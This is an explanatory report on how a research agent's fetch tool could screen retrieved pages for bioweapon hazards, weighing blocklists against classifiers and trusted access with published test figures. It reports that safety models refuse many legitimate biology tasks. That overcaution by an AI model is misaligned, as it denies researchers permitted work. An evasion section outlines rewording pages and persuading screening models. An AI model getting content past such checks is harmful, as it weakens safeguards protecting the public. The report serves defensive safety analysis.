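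*BioStudyBench* (2026) offers tasks closer to laboratory work. The agent gets a question from a recently published biomedical study, downloads public data and analyses it, and passes if its main estimate falls within the study's margin of error. Its search tools cover some large archives, including Zenodo, where researchers from any field can deposit files. If a task's data were only on Zenodo, a domain-level entry for Zenodo would make the task impossible, while a URL-level list would leave it unaffected. *BioStudyBench* cautions that a correct estimate doesn't prove that the analysis was sound, and recommends that experts also read a sample of the work.

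The experiment would have to be fairly large. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 50 to 45 percent takes about 1,560 runs in each condition by the usual formula for comparing two percentages, while detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent takes about 385. Running the same tasks in every condition would reduce these numbers. The researchers should also report results separately for tasks in which the agent requested something from the blocked host. If only one task in five needs GitHub, a fall of 25 points on those tasks lowers the overall success rate by only 5 points.

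The logs would supply several inputs to the break-even formula. The share of refused requests that were for stand-in pages would illustrate how to estimate the base rate, but the real rate would have to come from a developer's own users. The researchers could estimate *s* by checking how often the agent found what it needed on another site after a refusal, and whether it searched again. They could also check whether the final report told the user that a source was missing. The experiment couldn't estimate *H*, the harm from reaching a hazardous page.

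Testing four hosts under three kinds of restriction, plus one unrestricted condition, gives 13 conditions, or about 20,000 runs at the larger sample size. Wang and colleagues spent $384 running Tongyi Deep Research on about 6,800 questions, and about a dollar per question on Gemini Deep Research. At those prices, the runs would cost a little over $1,000 with Tongyi and about $20,000 with Gemini, excluding scoring. Tasks that involve downloading and analysing data would cost more, but labelling the stand-in pages by hand would probably still be the larger expense.

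## Tests of screening page by page

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers have tested page screens in other settings. Their results are a better guide to a screen's error rates than the invented ones in the break-even calculation.

### From a fetched page to a decision

A fetch tool first converts a page to plain text. The screen can then count how many terms from a technical word list appear in it, which takes almost no computing. If it finds too few, the page goes straight to the agent. Otherwise the text goes to a classifier, which splits long pages into chunks and gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above a threshold set by the developer, the screen flags the page.

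A language model can replace the classifier or review the pages the classifier flags. The developer gives the model a written description of what counts as hazardous and can change it without retraining. However, each check costs more and takes longer.

The screen then passes the page, redacts it or withholds it. In the `toxin-notes` repository on Codeyard, redaction might delete the quantities and growing conditions from a protocol and keep the introduction and references. This preserves more harmless text than withholding the page. However, a skilled reader may be able to work out the missing details, and finding every dangerous sentence is harder than recognising a dangerous page.

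### The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for training data. They removed documents on subjects related to biological weapons before training a language model, so that it would never learn those facts. Their targets were 24,453 biomedical papers, on subjects such as dual-use virology, that experts had selected as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The papers are not dangerous in themselves.

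O'Brien and colleagues compiled the keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers. They kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences in their collection were in target papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents containing two or more of these terms went on to the classifier, which they had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

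| Measure | Keywords alone | Keywords, then classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on labelled papers | 98.0% | Not reported |
| Precision on labelled papers | 58.3% | Not reported |
| Share removed from 89 million training documents | 9.4% | 5.0% |

Recall was nearly complete because the list is long and two matches are enough to flag a document. Precision was low for the same reason. A random sample of the terms includes a common medium for growing cells, standard enzymes for copying and joining DNA, and a public database of virus sequences, and thousands of harmless papers mention two of these. Based on the published figures, the keywords flagged roughly 53 percent of the harmless documents in the test.

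Most of those harmless documents were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them, which made the test hard. The keywords flagged only about 8 percent of ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues also report a precision of 44 percent on a second test set, but they drew its extra web pages from those the keyword list had already flagged, so the figure was bound to be lower.

In the final phase of training, the classifier released nearly half of what the keywords had flagged. Its recall and precision are unknown, but a test of the finished models suggests that it released mostly harmless documents. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2 percent on multiple-choice questions about the target subjects, where guessing gives 25 percent. Filtering with keywords alone lowered the score to 34.7 percent, and adding the classifier in the final phase gave 33.9 percent. This evidence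 is indirect, because the final phase contained only about a tenth of the training text.

Even so, O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's threshold very low, at about 0.01. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, then by the odds rule that doctors use for biopsies, this would mean treating one missed target document as about 94 times as bad as one lost harmless document. Such scores are often not accurate probabilities, however, and O'Brien and colleagues mention only that the threshold removed about 5 percent of the documents.

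The two stages together still removed some obviously harmless text, including an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that the Covid-19 pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices and a question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their false-positive rate is probably high. They did not measure accuracy on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have taken too much work.

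### From training data to live retrieval

Training can tolerate these errors because many documents teach the same thing. The filtered models showed no noticeable loss of general ability, although their developers had removed millions of harmless documents. If screening blocks the one paper an agent needs, the agent has no substitute unless another site has a copy.

O'Brien and colleagues could also run their filter just once, which took about a day and a half on 80 specialised processors, and nobody was waiting for a page. The people who wrote the training documents did not know about the filter, whereas someone who posts hazardous material today may try to get it past a screen.

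A screen is still necessary when a model's training data has been filtered. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of target papers and gave the filtered models each question with its abstract. The models answered well, so a model that has never learned a dangerous method could probably still use a page that describes it.

The earlier worked example assumed that a screen withholds 1 percent of harmless pages. If the rate is instead 5 percent, close to the share that this filter removed, and the other inputs stay the same, the screen is better than the URL list only when *H/b* exceeds about 1,700, up from 333. It remains better than the domain-level entry until *H/b* reaches about 95,000, down from 99,000. A fivefold rise in false positives therefore weakens the case for screening much more when the alternative is a URL list than when it is blocking the whole host.

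### A guard for deep research agents

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, tested a screen on pages that research agents retrieved from the web. Their paper, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, describes a system that checks the user's question, the agent's plan, each retrieved page and the final report. The system screens each page by applying simple rules to its address, and then a language model reads the title and text. It looks for malicious software, scams, fake news and instructions for illegal activities such as making drugs, so its targets only partly overlap with a hazard list's.

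The address rules flag link shorteners, raw IP addresses, addresses longer than 54 characters and paths with more than four parts. Huang and colleagues warn that these rules may produce false positives, and on a mixed-content host they would produce a great many. The path of a file on GitHub normally has at least five parts (the account, the repository, the word "blob", the branch and the file name), so the last rule would flag nearly every file on the site.

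Because of this risk, the system doesn't remove flagged pages. It gives them the lowest quality score, labels them as malicious and passes them to the model that writes the report. This may be enough for a scam, which a warned model can ignore, but it is too weak for a toxin protocol. The model would receive the whole method, and only the check of the final report could keep that method from the user.

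Across five models, the full system increased the share of attacks it stopped by an average of 16.5 percentage points, to between 54 and 61 percent. It wrongly refused about 6 percent of harmless cases, a lower rate than four of the five models had without it. Most of the gain in attacks stopped came from checking the user's question. In a test with one model, adding the page check to the question and plan checks raised the share of attacks stopped only from 48.4 to 50.1 percent, and wrongful refusals rose from 6.5 to 6.8 percent.

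Huang and colleagues also tested the page check on its own by having a language model rewrite retrieved pages as phishing lures and similar attacks. By the more lenient of two measures, the check detected 12 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the agent's model. These attacks were designed to be blatant, and a paper with a dangerous method in its supplementary notes would be harder to recognise. The main results don't include a corresponding false-positive rate for pages, so they can't show whether a stricter check would be worthwhile.

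The agents took two to five minutes per question without the checks, which added another 4.8 to 7.3 minutes. About 21 percent of the data also triggered a human review, which took 53 seconds per page on average. An agent that runs overnight and opens hundreds of pages could not wait for a person this often.

### Listing the hosts to screen

A simpler check is to have a language model look for planted advertising in search results. Zhang and colleagues, who also tested blocking eight user-content sites, estimated that checking every result adds 33 to 61 percent to the number of model calls in the three open agents they studied, while checking only results from user-content sites adds 7 to 11 percent. For Co-STORM, the agent in their blocking test, the selective check adds 2.1 calls per question instead of 12.5.

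This suggests an intermediate design, in which the fetch tool screens pages from listed hosts instead of blocking the hosts outright. If Codeyard were on such a list, the tool would still open any of its million pages, but would check the text before passing it to the agent. An ideal screen would withhold the three hazardous pages in `toxin-notes` and pass the other 17. Pages from unlisted hosts would go to the agent unchecked.

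A mistaken entry does much less damage in this design. Listing a harmless host uses some computing and causes an occasional false positive, whereas blocking it would cut the agent off from everything there. The developer can therefore list hosts generously, without first estimating how much hazardous material each one holds. Domain-level entries are also precise enough, so it matters less that many current products lack path filtering.

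The estimate of 7 to 11 percent is probably too low for a scientific agent. Zhang and colleagues counted sites such as Reddit and YouTube, but a scientific agent would get a larger share of its results from code hosts and preprint servers. Their agents also received mostly short search snippets, and a model needs far more computing to read a 20-page paper. A keyword filter would save some model calls. It would clear more than 90 percent of ordinary web pages without a model but, judging by the *Deep Ignorance* test, only about half of biology papers.

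The design also needs access to the text, which a developer may lack when search results arrive encrypted or a program in the sandbox downloads a compressed repository. The list can also omit a host that matters. Zhang and colleagues make this point about blocking, which misses publicly writable sites outside the list and ordinary sites that an attacker has taken over.

They also doubt that a small, cheap classifier could replace the language model, because nobody has a labelled collection of planted advertising to train it on, advertisers would keep changing their methods, and false positives would remove useful discussions. Labels are easier to get in biology, where O'Brien and colleagues could use papers that experts had already sorted. Other sciences may need similar collections before a cheap screen is possible.

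### Safeguards that refuse legitimate biology

Some of the best public evidence on false positives in biology comes from safeguards that check users' requests. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, reports giving openly available safety models 40 legitimate research tasks. Llama Guard 4 refused 22 of them, Qwen3Guard 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard 11 each. Llama Guard 4 still scored best of the group on a measure that gives equal weight to dangerous and legitimate tasks.

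The tasks these models refused most often all named a disease or a germ. They included a set of tools for studying *Salmonella* genomes and a gene drive (a genetic change meant to spread through a wild population) against malaria. A screen built on the same models would probably also flag pages on these subjects, which vaccine and public-health researchers need.

With only 40 tasks, the true refusal rate for Llama Guard 4 could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. LatchBio also has a commercial interest in fewer refusals. Still, if a screen withheld 27.5 percent of harmless pages, the rate for the two most permissive models, and caught 95 percent of hazardous ones, it would be better than the URL list when *H/b* was above about 9,200 and better than a domain-level entry when *H/b* was below about 72,000. LatchBio's title suggests that such high recall is optimistic for these models.

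Researchers also complain about the safeguards in commercial models. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* concludes from interviews that model safeguards often restrict benevolent use. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, who described his daily experience of using leading AI models for bioengineering in May 2026 as "one of frustration". In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux argued that Claude Fable 5's safeguards at release would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

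These complaints show what kinds of work the safeguards disrupt, but they give little evidence of how often this happens, because people whose questions go through have no reason to post about it. A developer needs a test with both dangerous and harmless cases. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes such a test for models' answers, and a similar one for retrieved pages would be useful.

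### Trusted access for researchers

Some developers relax their safeguards for researchers whose identity and work they have checked. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have trusted-access programmes that vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities. Google DeepMind is also looking to give trusted access to its Gemini models and specialised science models through its work with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

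The same idea could apply to retrieved pages. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could let its model read databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. A page screen could have a higher threshold for a vetted virologist, or let a flagged page through and log it. In the break-even formula, vetting lowers *H*, because vetted users are less likely to be planning an attack, and probably raises *b*, because they need more borderline pages.

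Vetting also produces errors. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a subscriber of about three years complained that the safeguards had blocked ordinary genomics and laboratory planning. According to the notice, eligible researchers could apply for trusted access, but scientists at large institutions can presumably prove their eligibility more easily than students, independent researchers or small laboratories in poorer countries.

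Vetting an account also doesn't guarantee who is using it. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some requests reached Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, and that some users hid their location and the purpose of their work. Developers therefore need to monitor trusted accounts as well as approve them. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, describes managed access and model safeguards as one of four layers of defence, along with control of materials such as synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace its source.

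### Dual-use papers and methods in several parts

A basic objection to page screening is that a paper's text is often not enough to determine whether the paper is hazardous. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told The Irish Times that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Withholding such a paper harms users who are developing treatments, but releasing it may help someone make a weapon.

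This is a strong objection to a screen with a single threshold for everyone. Trusted access partly addresses it, and redaction may help further, because many users need a paper's findings but not the details of its method. Neither helps an unvetted researcher who needs those details. A URL list has the same difficulty, since its compiler also has to judge whether the paper is hazardous, but the compiler can take a week and ask a specialist, while a screen has to classify the paper in seconds.

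A screen that reads one page at a time can also miss a method that is dangerous only when someone combines several papers. The developer could reduce this risk by checking the agent's accumulated notes and its final report, as DeepResearchGuard does with reports. This check would cover what the agent has combined, but only after the model has read all the parts.

### Evasion

People who want hazardous material to reach an agent can reword, translate or reformat it until the screen no longer recognises it. They can also add text meant to persuade the screening model that the page is safe. Screens can have unintended gaps too. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English and suspect that this caused some of its errors on translation exercises.

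Evasion makes screening less reliable against a determined person, but many people who publish hazardous pages have no reason to attempt it. A scientist who publishes a risky protocol as ordinary research wants other scientists to find and understand it. A developer can also keep URL-level and page-level entries for the worst known documents, which block them at their original addresses even if the screen misses them. For a file that the screen can't read, such as a scanned image, the developer has to either run a slower check or withhold it.

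### Uneven judgments

Two screens can classify the same page differently. When Huang and colleagues changed only the model that ran their checks, GPT-5 stopped 62.5 percent of attacks and refused 5.9 percent of harmless cases, while GPT-4o stopped 53.6 percent and refused 3.7 percent. A developer who replaces the screening model could therefore block or unblock pages without intending to. An agent might also lose access to a paper it had already read, which would make its research hard to reproduce.

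Storing each decision under the document's fingerprint would give every user with the same level of access the same result, and the stored decisions would gradually form a page-level list. DeepResearchGuard does something similar by looking up earlier cases that resemble the new one before it decides. However, matching by resemblance lets one wrong decision influence the decisions on many similar pages, which fingerprints avoid. With fingerprints, a reviewer who finds a mistake has to correct it only once, but an edited copy needs a new decision.
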